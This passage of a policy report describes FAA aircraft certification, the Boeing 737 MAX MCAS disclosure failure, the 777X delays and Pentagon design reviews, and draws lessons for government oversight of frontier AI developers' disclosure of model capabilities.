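If a company is new to certification, an FAA project manager explains the process before it applies. The company can also ask about rules and policy, but it gets full access to the agency's specialists only after applying. The NRC offers more help before a company applies.

Once a company commits to bringing an aircraft to market, it gives the FAA a familiarization briefing. The company describes the current design, especially any new or unusual features, and explains how the aircraft will operate, who will supply the main parts and when it hopes to finish. The FAA uses the briefing to start planning which specialists it will need.

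The most important document from this phase is the certification plan. In it, the company lists the rules it thinks apply and says how it will show that it complies, for example by flight test, calculation or comparison with an earlier design. It also identifies the parts and aircraft it will test and proposes a schedule. The FAA has required these plans since 2005, after years of only recommending that companies share them.

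Much of this information does not exist at the start of a complex project, so the FAA can accept an incomplete plan and let the company fill it in later. But if the plan suggests that the company does not understand how much work certification involves, FAA staff should reject the application.

### Requirements definition

After the company applies, the FAA appoints a project manager and a team of engineers, test pilots, manufacturing inspectors, and specialists in operations and maintenance. For a new aircraft, it also sets up a type certification board of FAA managers. The board meets the company when the project is about to enter a new phase or when a problem is delaying it. At the first formal meeting, they discuss new features and likely problems, and agree on a schedule.

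The FAA's main decision in this phase is the certification basis, the exact list of rules that the aircraft must meet. For a new type, the list normally contains the versions of the rules in force on the day the company applied. Once the company agrees to the list, the FAA will not impose new policy on the project, except to prevent an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other companies to correct. The company can therefore design for a stable set of rules, although a slow project may meet standards that are many years old.

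The FAA can adjust the list in some ways. If a company cannot meet a rule literally, it can try to show that other features of the design make the aircraft just as safe. It can also petition for an exemption, which the FAA may grant only if doing so benefits the public and does not reduce safety.

Work can continue before the company and the FAA have settled every rule, as long as both accept the risks. The company may have to redesign and retest parts of the aircraft, and the FAA may not have the right staff free at a critical moment. They often put their commitments into a joint plan, but the FAA cannot use it to promise a certificate by a fixed date. Executive Order 14300, by contrast, set deadlines for the NRC.

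### Issue papers

An issue paper is the FAA's written record of a disputed or novel point. FAA staff used to handle such points in conversations and letters, so many disagreements surfaced only late in a project, according to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014). A paper now records the negotiation with the company and its outcome. The project manager collects the papers in an "issues book" for the company and everyone on the project, and the FAA must close them before it issues a certificate.

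Paper G-1 sets out the certification basis and justifies the version chosen for each rule. The most common kind of paper deals with an unusual method of showing compliance. Others record what a company must do about a feature that could make the aircraft unsafe.

FAA staff are not supposed to write issue papers about routine matters, but a matter that is routine for an experienced manufacturer may be significant for a new one. When staff write the same paper for many projects, the FAA considers the policy mature enough to publish as general guidance. Issue papers may contain trade secrets, so outsiders often see only the resulting rules and findings.

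### Special conditions

When existing rules do not adequately cover a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which are binding rules for a particular aircraft project. In the 1980s, for example, manufacturers were using composite materials in the primary structure of small airplanes, but the rules had no suitable standards for them. The FAA relied on special conditions until 1993, when it added standards for composites to the general rules.

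The FAA office handling the project usually begins with an issue paper explaining why the existing rules are inadequate. If the agency's policy division agrees, the office drafts a special condition with the company. FAA lawyers review the draft, and the agency normally publishes it for public comment before issuing the final version. A company cannot avoid this procedure by promising to comply voluntarily, because the FAA wants an exact record of the rules that applied. The agency can change a special condition or add another as tests reveal more about the design, and it can use the same condition for later aircraft with the same feature.

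For special conditions, a feature counts as novel if regulators did not foresee it when they wrote the rules, even if engineers have used it for years. The FAA cannot use special conditions to tighten the rules for ordinary features. A special condition must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, neither higher nor lower.

Having an established level of safety makes the FAA's task more manageable. With composites, its engineers already knew how safe an airplane's structure had to be and could concentrate on how to show that a structure made from a new material met that standard. A regulator of frontier AI could borrow the FAA's procedure, but it would have no such level to match.

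### Compliance planning

In the third phase, the FAA decides which parts of the project its own staff will examine. They have time for only a small fraction of the work. They must handle special conditions, unusual findings and anything critical to safety themselves, and they can delegate most of the rest to company employees or other private persons. The FAA tells the company which findings it has reserved, but not which delegated findings it intends to check.

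The company completes its certification plan and agrees with the FAA on the conformity inspections, in which an inspector compares a part or an aircraft with its drawings and specifications. The FAA makes the final decision on what to inspect. Before FAA staff approve test plans or watch any tests, they should be satisfied that the certification plan would show compliance if everything in it succeeded. Agreeing on the evidence in advance makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient test after seeing the results.

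### Implementation

To produce the evidence, the company writes step-by-step instructions for each test and defines what counts as passing, and the FAA approves both. The company then signs a statement that the test article matches the design. An inspector checks this before the official test begins, because results from an article that doesn't match may not apply to the aircraft the company wants to sell. An engineer can also ask the inspector to check whether a part is at one end of its permitted size range, since this could affect the result.

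An FAA engineer or an authorized substitute watches at least the most critical parts of the test. The test might involve dropping the landing gear, setting fire to materials or repeatedly stressing a part to see when it fails.

The company's own pilots usually fly the aircraft first, under an experimental certificate, and the company reports the results to the FAA. The FAA decides which flights to repeat. Its pilots can begin official test flights only after it has examined enough of the technical data to expect that the aircraft will meet the rules and has issued a type inspection authorization. It can also grant the authorization in phases, checking before each group of tests that the aircraft is safe enough for them.

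During the official flights, FAA pilots check the aircraft's performance, handling and equipment. Further flights test whether its systems work reliably. If the FAA finds that something does not comply, it notifies the company in writing, and the company must resolve the problem before it can get a certificate.

At the end, the company submits reports explaining how its evidence shows compliance, and a formal statement that the design meets the rules. A false statement would violate the FAA's falsification rules. FAA staff may choose not to read some of the supporting data, but they can examine it at any time.

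The agency must then find that the aircraft complies with the rules and that no feature makes it unsafe for its intended category. The second finding matters because a design could satisfy every rule and still be dangerous. The certification board formalizes the decision at its last meeting. In August 2026, for example, the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX-7 after requiring clearer warnings for pilots and a fix for overheating engine inlets, according to Xinhua's *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 after nearly decade-long review* (2026).

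### After certification

The company must finish its maintenance instructions by the time the first aircraft is delivered or receives its own airworthiness certificate, whichever is later. The FAA continues to look for safety problems once aircraft are in service and can require corrections.

Within 90 days of issuing the certificate, FAA staff also complete a report on the official inspections and tests. It lists every change to the prototype during the test program and separates those the company chose to make from those the FAA required after a failed test. The report is a useful record of what the review achieved, but it omits earlier changes that the company made because it expected the FAA to object. For large new airplanes, the project manager generally also writes a summary of the major issues and their solutions, partly to help with later projects.

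### The Boeing 777X

Boeing launched the 777X, a family of large long-haul jets, in 2013, according to Air Data News. The 777X first flew in 2020, according to the German broadcaster DW. At the end of November 2026, Boeing was still waiting for the FAA to certify it.

The FAA has authorized the official flight tests in phases. Boeing's chief financial officer, Jay Malave, said that the FAA approved the second phase in early 2025 and that the company had expected approval for the next major phase that summer or early fall (quoted in Aviation News Online's *Boeing narrows third quarter losses*). That approval did not come by then. In October 2025, Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and recorded a $4.9 billion charge, bringing the program's total charges to about $15 billion.

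Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the certification process for the 777X's delay and said the company had not discovered any new technical problems, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). Boeing (2025) also said the airplane was performing well in flight tests. This could all be true without the FAA being at fault, since an aircraft can fly well before the company has produced all the evidence the rules require. But outsiders have trouble judging whether the FAA was careful or merely slow, because it cannot publish Boeing's technical data without permission.

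Flight-test authorizations came faster in 2026. Boeing (2026) announced that it had received another in the first quarter, and its second-quarter results (2026) reported one more, for a phase called 4B.

In February 2026, GE Aerospace disclosed that it was examining a seal that connects the front and rear sections of the GE9X, the engine that powers the 777X. Tests had shown that the seal was less durable than GE expected. GE redesigned it and began shipping engines with the new version to Boeing in the third quarter, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*.

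The new seal needs its own FAA certification, but GE said Boeing could keep using the old one for the certification work already under way. The FAA can therefore review a changed part separately while the rest of the project continues. This works only if the earlier test results still hold with the new seal.

In mid-September, GE's chief financial officer was confident that the seal would not delay the aircraft's entry into service in 2027. But according to airliners.de's *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, Ortberg announced further delays and attributed them to the engine's pending approval. On October 27, the Chinese financial news site East Money (2026) reported Ortberg as saying that Boeing still lacked FAA authorization to complete the certification flight tests. In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as "heading for yet another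 delay."

Phased authorizations let the FAA hold back an aircraft without rejecting it. At each phase, the agency can ask for more evidence while the company continues the tests it already has permission to do. But early involvement did not prevent expensive surprises. By the time official flight tests begin, the company has built the aircraft and probably taken orders, so even a small change can be costly, and FAA staff know this when they ask for one.

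### Why the FAA can work in parallel

The FAA can review an aircraft design that is still changing because most of its rules stay the same. A manufacturer knows years in advance what it will have to show, and the FAA issues special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover. Without settled rules, FAA engineers could still attend meetings and ask questions, but they and the company would have little basis for agreeing on which tests would be enough.

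Certifying a product while it is being designed also requires something definite to test. An inspector can compare an aircraft with its drawings, and the company can record changes between flights. An AI developer could likewise save a copy of a model for officials to test. But no drawing specifies how the model should behave, and further training might change its behavior in ways that are hard to trace.

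Finally, the company has to want the certificate enough to stay in the process. Boeing has continued with the 777X despite the heavy charges, and it cannot deliver the aircraft to airlines until the FAA approves the design. If the process were voluntary, a frontier AI developer could leave as soon as the review looked likely to delay a release.

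## What officials miss when the company does the checking

Most of the people who check a new Boeing airliner against the FAA's rules work for Boeing. The FAA delegates to them the authority to make findings on its behalf. Delegation lets a small agency certify very complex aircraft. It also helps explain why FAA engineers did not understand a crucial part of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in its first two years of service, killing 346 people.

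### Who acts for the FAA

Under federal law (49 U.S.C. 44702(d)), the FAA may delegate the examinations, tests and inspections needed for a certificate to a qualified private person. The agency can withdraw this authority at any time and can reverse a decision it finds unreasonable. According to Elias (2021) in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, in the 1940s officials began appointing individual engineers and inspectors at manufacturers as designees. Since 2005 the FAA has also authorized whole companies through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). An authorized company sets up a unit of its own employees to do the delegated work. By March 2021, 13 of the roughly 1,600 manufacturers the FAA oversaw could do type certification work on their own products this way.

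Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they represent the FAA when making a delegated finding and must then act independently of the company. When Boeing's designers submit a safety analysis, a unit member can accept it for the FAA if the agency has delegated that finding. Otherwise, the member can only recommend approval, and an FAA engineer decides.

The FAA uses the company's certification plan to decide how closely to involve itself in each finding, and is supposed to handle any unusual or safety-critical ones itself. But when a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification of the 737 MAX's flight controls after the crashes, it could not tell how items were chosen for presentation to the FAA's Boeing office (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). Other countries' regulators have published criteria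 for this choice, such as how critical or novel an item is.

Official figures for the amount of delegation vary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA delegated more than 90 percent of certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to AVweb. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, and later handed over more. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87 percent of the certification, according to a government audit quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. These percentages don't measure how much the FAA could see, because they do not weight the work by its importance. The agency could delegate 90 percent of the findings and lose little insight if it kept the most important ones.

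### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA would need far more staff to do all this work itself. At the time of the international team's review, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Only two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft program. Draft slides released by the FAA (2023) include a projection that Boeing's certification submissions would grow by 15 percent a year, adding to the workload of an office that was already short of capacity.

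Hiring would solve only part of the problem. The engineers who know the most about a new design are usually the ones working on it, and a regulator that refused their help would have to learn everything secondhand. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays involved and supervises the designees.

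The safety record also supports delegation. In October 2019 the team's chair, Christopher Hart, noted that the United States had had only one airline passenger death in more than ten years, and that the world average over five years was about one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The FAA delegated much of its certification work throughout that period. This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, although pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit. The U.S. figure also excludes both MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

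Before those crashes, Boeing and Textron executives asked Congress for more delegation, and a 2018 law directed the FAA to make full use of its power to delegate.

### How MCAS grew more powerful

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, and its nose tended to pitch up in some conditions. To meet the FAA's handling rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail.

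Boeing designed the first version of MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In March 2016, soon after the first test flight, Boeing changed the software to work at low speed too. It could now move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.55, according to the FAA's 2024 proposed rule, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*.

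MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. If the pilots pulled the nose back up with the trim controls, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed it down again.

In its safety assessments, Boeing considered a single mistaken activation but not repeated ones. It also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree. That figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognize a failure and three to react. But test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's numbers and cited several in which pilots took much longer.

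Boeing rated an MCAS failure below catastrophic, the category for failures that could destroy the aircraft. FAA rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Because of the lower rating, Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). Later investigations generally found that the rating should have been catastrophic.

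On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after another false reading, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA's flight-test personnel knew that MCAS had changed, AIN reported, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told investigators that they did not.

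The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Many of the documents were revisions of ones for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that evaluated pilot training was not fully aware of the system.

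Boeing did not send the FAA its formal safety assessments of MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. By then official flight tests were about to begin, and the international team thought it was much too late for the FAA to influence the design. FAA managers told investigators that this timing was not unusual. The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

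The FAA originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers to review, but later delegated them. Elias dates the delegation of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to September 2016, six months after Boeing made the software more powerful.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way. The paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. Nobody can prove this, but the FAA uses issue papers to examine unfamiliar features like this one.

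### What the investigators blamed

The international team put much of the blame on poor communication and a lack of FAA staff. Members of Boeing's unit were supposed to try to resolve questions within the unit before involving FAA experts. They could call the FAA on narrow technical points, but they had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The team also found signs that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work were under undue pressure.

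The Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, audited the certification process and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedures, which still led to "a significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the FAA's rule on changes to existing designs.

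The harshest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It accuses Boeing's management of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight," and cites a survey in which 54 percent of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said the agency did not delegate appropriately. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the other investigations support its central claim that Boeing did not tell the FAA enough.

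The committee also found that some Boeing designees, who represented the FAA, had noticed important certification problems and raised them inside the company without keeping the agency adequately informed.

The inspector general's finding may be the most worrying one for other regulators, because a company can apparently complete the whole process while the regulator misunderstands what its product does. Stricter enforcement might have been enough if Boeing had skipped a required step.

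### The duty to disclose safety critical information

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it unlawful to interfere with members of company units, and it repealed parts of the 2018 law that had pushed for faster certification and more delegation. Section 105 deals with what the FAA gets to see. It covers new and amended type certificates for transport category airplanes, which include most airliners. The FAA must require companies to submit five kinds of "safety critical information":

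- the design, functions and possible failures of any system that can operate a critical flight control, or change the airplane's path or speed, without a command from the crew
- the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, including how they show the crew which mode they are in
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic result
- any handling problem that would break the FAA's rules if software did not correct it
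- a safety assessment of the automatic systems above, and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

Companies must provide this information even if the FAA has delegated the related findings. Under the FAA's proposed rule, they would have to give it to the agency itself rather than to a designee.

MCAS would fall under the first and fourth items because of what it did, however small Boeing thought the risk was, and that is an improvement. But in explaining the first item, the FAA refers to systems whose failure would present a risk "rated hazardous or catastrophic," and the company usually does the rating. A company that underestimates a danger might therefore still leave something out.

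After its first submission, a company must still disclose new information, or a change to the design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what it submitted. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (Notice N 8110.120) defines this broadly, to include any change that could affect a showing of compliance, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's decision about what to delegate. Boeing's 2016 change to MCAS would very likely have qualified, because the FAA might have kept the review of the flight control computer with its own engineers if it had understood the change.

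Section 105 also requires the FAA to set milestones for checking whether changes have made a system novel or unusual, in which case it may need special conditions. The notice calls these "gates" and places them in the certification plan. They coincide with the delivery of documents such as hazard assessments, software plans and training requirements. At each gate, the FAA and the company assess the system together.

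Engineers consider many changes that they never make, and the FAA does not want reports on all of them. Under the notice, a company should report a change once it is "more likely than not" that the final design will include it. The company should also notify the FAA once earlier information is no longer valid or sufficient. This is a reasonable compromise, but the company estimates how likely a change is. If it reported a change in June, the FAA would have trouble proving that the change had already been likely in March.

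The notice, signed on March 24, 2026, extends an interim policy from November 2023 and does not have the force of law. The binding version would be the rule that the FAA proposed in January 2024 (docket FAA-2024-0159). According to the notice, that rulemaking was still under way more than five years after Congress passed the act, and the FAA does not appear to have finished it since.

The proposed rule is much more specific about timing. A company would have to submit its safety-critical information within a year of applying or six months before its target certification date, whichever came first. It would then have three business days to report a material change. For the MAX, the submission deadline would have fallen in mid-2013, more than three years before the FAA received Boeing's assessments of MCAS.

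The FAA expects the rule to cost little, because companies already submit most of this information during certification. The main benefit would be that engineers received it early and clearly labeled, and did not have to piece together a system from several documents. They would still need time to read it. A separate proposal from the FAA (2026) might free some of that time by writing many common special conditions and exemptions into the general rules, so that staff spend less time on features that are no longer new.

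### Relying on an AI developer's own tests

A government that relies on an AI developer's own model evaluations depends on the company much as the FAA depended on Boeing, but with fewer protections. Members of Boeing's unit have a legal duty to the FAA, which can overrule them or take back their authority. An AI developer's testers normally answer only to their employer. Officials who receive the results may not know which tests the company left out or how hard its staff tried to find a problem.

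Something like the MCAS change could easily happen with a frontier model. A developer might test an intermediate version and tell officials that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Further training might then give the model that ability. Officials would be relying on a statement that was true when the developer made it but no longer is. The staff who knew about the new ability might not be the ones who write to the government.

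A duty to report anything that would "materially alter" an earlier submission could prevent this. For example, the developer would have to tell officials if a model scored much higher on a hacking test or if a safeguard stopped working. Lawmakers could create this duty without requiring a licence to release a model. They could also copy the idea of basing disclosure on what a system does. The rules might then cover any model that can act on outside computer systems without human approval, even if its developer considered it safe.

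The government would need to make sure the reports reached people who could understand them. Some FAA employees knew about the new version of MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, so their knowledge made no difference.

The "more likely than not" test would be harder to copy for AI. An aircraft company usually has to settle on a design change well before it can build, test and certify the result. An AI developer may choose which version of a model to release only days before launch, which would leave officials almost no time to respond. They would get more warning if the developer had to report important test results as they came in, whether or not it had decided to release the version tested.

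## Staged design reviews in defense acquisition

Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS reached the FAA late in the certification process. When the government buys a weapon, it can write delivery dates for such documents into the contract. It can also make the contractor explain the documents at design reviews, which are formal meetings where officials and engineers check a design against set criteria before work moves on.

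Two Pentagon instructions govern this process for most major weapons. Instruction 5000.85 covers the milestones, at which a senior official decides whether a program may enter its next phase. Instruction 5000.88, the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), covers the engineering reviews. The department began another round of reforms in 2025, and its strategy that November includes plans to modernize systems engineering. But the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), still cites both instructions.

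### From requirements to a finished weapon

At the system requirements review, officials and the contractor confirm that they understand the requirements the same way and that a test could show whether the weapon meets them. For example, "able to use short runways" has to be restated as a distance in feet.

The system functional review divides the weapon's job into functions. An air defense system, for example, has to detect a target, track it and guide a missile to it, and each function needs its own performance figures. The preliminary design review then examines which hardware and software will perform each function, and the critical design review checks whether the detailed design is ready to build.

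Before formal testing, a test readiness review covers the test article, procedures, facilities and staff. After testing, officials compare the results with the requirements in a system verification review or functional configuration audit. A production readiness review covers the factory. In the physical configuration audit, inspectors compare a production unit with its drawings, much as the FAA does in a conformity inspection.

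Not every program holds all of these reviews. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the program manager, the official in charge of buying the weapon, can choose between the requirements review and the functional review, and between the verification review and the functional audit. An approved engineering plan can waive others. At each review, the manager should work from the program's shared digital engineering data where feasible, so that officials can examine more than the contractor's slides.

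### The preliminary design review

The exact criteria come from the program's engineering plan and the contract. Before the preliminary design review, the contractor should normally have resolved the main problems from the functional review, divided the system's requirements among its major parts, and reviewed the design of each part separately.

The contractor also sends the government documents to read before the review. These usually include specifications for the major parts, descriptions of how they connect, early drawings, the software architecture, a hazard analysis, a list of risks and a draft test plan. Studies comparing alternative designs are especially useful because they show officials which designs the contractor rejected and why.

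The contractor's engineers present the design, often with their main suppliers. The program manager and the government's lead engineer attend, along with specialists in testing, safety, cost and maintenance, and people from the service that will use the weapon. Programs also bring in outside experts, who have less reason to defend earlier decisions.

To complete the review, the contractor has to show that the design can meet the requirements within the planned cost and schedule, that its parts should work together, and that the remaining risks are low enough to start detailed design.

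Contractors rarely fail a design review outright. Officials record each problem as an action item, with a person responsible and a deadline. If the problems are serious, officials can keep the review open or schedule another one for the weak parts of the design. The program manager can also accept the risk and continue. Some flexibility is necessary, since one late document shouldn't stop a whole program, but it also allows a program to complete a review with important questions still open.

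### The critical design review

By the critical design review, the contractor should have dealt with the action items from the preliminary review and finished the detailed design of the major parts. The documents now include drawings that a factory could build from, detailed software designs, final descriptions of how the parts connect, manufacturing plans, and updated calculations of properties such as weight and reliability. Manufacturing specialists and testers have a larger role than at the preliminary review.

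Program managers have an interest in a favorable design review. In February 2011, the Pentagon stopped requiring them to report on their own critical design reviews (Liang 2011, *Review Tweak*). Instead, its central systems engineering office would take part in the reviews and write a brief assessment. The official reason was efficiency, but the change also moved the reporting to an office with less at stake in the result.

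The contractor passes if the design is complete enough to build and test, and if analysis indicates that the result will meet the requirements. The options after a poor review are the same as before, but they cost more because the contractor may already have ordered materials and hired workers, and a change to one part can mean redrawing several others.

### How reviews connect to money

The government commits to a major weapon at Milestone B, when the program enters engineering and manufacturing development. The program enters production at Milestone C. An official called the milestone decision authority makes both decisions.

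Congress has tied the preliminary design review to Milestone B. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), the deciding official had to receive the review, formally assess it, and certify on that basis that the program had a high likelihood of accomplishing its mission. Congress weakened this requirement in December 2024. Under the current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official must confirm that certain factors "were considered." One is that the program has had a preliminary design review and a formal assessment after it, or an equivalent. The official must still ensure there is enough information to justify starting development, but no longer has to certify that the program is likely to succeed.

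Other parts of the law are stricter. The official must sign a written record of the decision and send it to Congress within 15 days. If the program later changes in a way that undermines the basis for the decision, the program manager must notify the official immediately, and the official may rescind the approval. This notification rule resembles the FAA's "materially alter" test, except that the duty falls on a government employee, who first has to learn of the change from the contractor.

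The critical design review has no milestone of its own. The next milestone, Milestone C, may be years away, so a program with a weak detailed design can keep spending its development money unless someone intervenes.

The contract determines much of what officials see between reviews. It normally includes a contract data requirements list, which specifies the format, due date and recipients of each document the contractor must deliver, and whether the government must approve it. If officials leave a useful analysis off the list, they may have to negotiate for it later, although government staff at the contractor's plant may learn of it anyway. The contract can also tie payments to completing a review, which encourages the contractor to prepare for the review but also to call it complete too early.

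On many large contracts, officials also receive regular earned value reports, which compare the work done with the plan and the money spent. *Technical Assessment*, a chapter of an older Pentagon guidebook, lists these reports alongside design reviews as ways to measure a program's progress. If a contractor planned to finish $10 million worth of design work by June, but has finished work budgeted at $8 million (the earned value) and spent $11 million, it is $2 million behind schedule and $3 million over cost. Each dollar has bought about 73 cents' worth of planned work, and at that rate a $50 million job would cost about $69 million.

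These figures can reveal trouble well before the next review, but they depend on someone deciding what counts as finished. If the contractor counts a drawing as finished and later has to redo it, the report will have overstated the design's progress.

### Does design knowledge predict cost and delay?

GAO has tested whether programs do better when more is known at each review. It considers a design stable if the contractor has released at least 90 percent of the design drawings by the critical design review.

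In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), the differences between programs were large:

| Practice | Unit cost change, with / without the practice | Schedule growth, with / without the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development starts | −13.1% / +33.6% | 11.6% / 46.3% |
| 90 percent of drawings released by the critical design review | −5.5% / +45.1% | 10.3% / 50.3% |
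| Test of a complete prototype by the critical design review | not listed | 13.3% / 43.2% |

(GAO's online summary omits the minus sign before 5.5, but the difference it reports, 50.6 percentage points, works only if the figure is negative.)

These results were statistically significant, but the sample was probably small, since the previous year's analysis in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) covered 17 programs. In 2019, the third practice was demonstrating critical technologies before development, but in 2020 it was testing a prototype. The findings on the preliminary design review and the drawings appeared in both years, so they deserve more confidence.

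Even then, a correlation doesn't prove that the reviews saved money. A program with a simple design and familiar technology can more easily finish its drawings on time, and it would probably have stayed closer to its budget anyway. A well-run program office might be good at both. The true effect of finishing the drawings could be much smaller than 50 points.

Two aircraft programs illustrate how missing knowledge causes delay. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023), the T-7A training jet entered development in 2018 without a preliminary design review. Tests later showed that its ejection system did not meet airworthiness requirements, and the program declared a schedule breach in June 2022. The VC-25B, the new presidential aircraft, completed its critical design review in January 2020 with less than 90 percent of its drawings released. Wiring design errors, problems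 with interior suppliers and a shortage of workers then contributed to a delay of more than two years.

GAO's third example is less convincing. The Navy's Infrared Search and Track system, a sensor for fighter jets, passed its critical design review in 2012 although no complete prototype had been tested. It was later delayed by three years because 20 to 30 percent of certain parts failed to meet specifications. An early prototype might have shown that the design was hard to manufacture, but it might equally have been built from good parts and worked.

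Most programs still reached the critical design review without the recommended knowledge. In the 2023 assessment, 22 of 35 programs had completed the preliminary design review on time, but only 8 of 26 had released 90 percent of their drawings on time, and 5 of 23 had tested a complete prototype on time.

GAO has since put more emphasis on speed. Slides presenting the 2025 edition of its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* describe a change in main theme from "knowledge attainment" to "speed to market." In the 2026 edition, GAO criticizes the Pentagon for fixing requirements early and then developing weapons in a rigid sequence, because a weapon can be obsolete by the time it arrives. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. GAO prefers the approach of leading companies, which repeatedly design, test and revise a product, and define its requirements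 as they learn what works.

GAO objects mainly to deciding everything at the start, when officials know the least, and does not argue for skipping the evidence. It also found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's faster acquisition route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they entered, and it recommended that programs mature such technologies first or develop them separately.

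### The Constellation-class frigate

In the Navy's frigate program, the government had access to the design but misjudged its progress. The Navy planned to buy up to 20 Constellation-class frigates for more than $22 billion, and awarded the construction contract to the shipbuilder Fincantieri Marinette Marine in 2020. To reduce technical risk, the Navy chose to modify an existing ship design and use many technologies that had already worked on other ships.

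The Navy then let construction begin before the design was finished. In May 2024, GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) reported that work on the first ship was at a standstill and that the Navy expected delivery to be three years late. The functional design was still unstable more than 18 months after construction began, according to GAO findings quoted by Breaking Defense (2024). The functional design sets features such as the ship's structure and the routes of its main pipes and cables. Until it was stable, the shipbuilder could not rely on the detailed drawings workers needed to build large sections of the ship.

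GAO also criticized the Navy for measuring the design's progress largely by the number of design documents completed, not by their quality. A document could count as progress even if it rested on assumptions that would soon change. GAO's own 90 percent test has a similar weakness, since it counts released drawings but doesn't measure whether they are correct.

The program manager, Captain Andy Gold, later said that some of the delay came from not understanding how complex it would be to adapt the original design to Navy specifications (Defense Daily, *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year*). Each change reduced the safety expected from choosing a proven design.

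By 2024, the Navy had identified nearly $310 million in cost growth on the first four ships, which it blamed on inflation and economic conditions. Its fixed-price incentive contract let the contractor earn more for finishing early and could make it pay part of the cost of falling behind, but these incentives didn't help much once work had started on an unfinished design.

In November 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan cut the program to two ships. The Navy had planned 20 ships but ordered only six, so reports differ on the size of the cut. Work had not begun on the four cancelled ships, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bloomberg Government's *Navy Cuts Orders for Frigate Trump Once Touted as ‘Beautiful’* (2025) reported that Phelan presented the decision as part of a new emphasis on expanding the fleet quickly, while GAO linked it to years of design instability.

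Even the remaining two ships are uncertain. Delivery of the first had been delayed to April 2029, according to gCaptain's *Navy and Coast Guard Keep Building Ships Before the Blueprints Are Finished*. In March 2026, Navy officials said they had told the shipbuilder to stop ordering material for both ships while the Navy decided whether the material was needed. They planned to spend $2 billion finding other work for the shipyard and training and keeping its workers.

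The Navy's replacement, the FF(X), will also use an existing design, that of the Coast Guard's Legend-class cutter, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Announces New Small Surface Combatant* (2025). The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes about $1.4 billion for one ship, according to Janes. The new program could avoid the Constellation's problems if the Navy makes few changes to the cutter or finishes designing them before construction.

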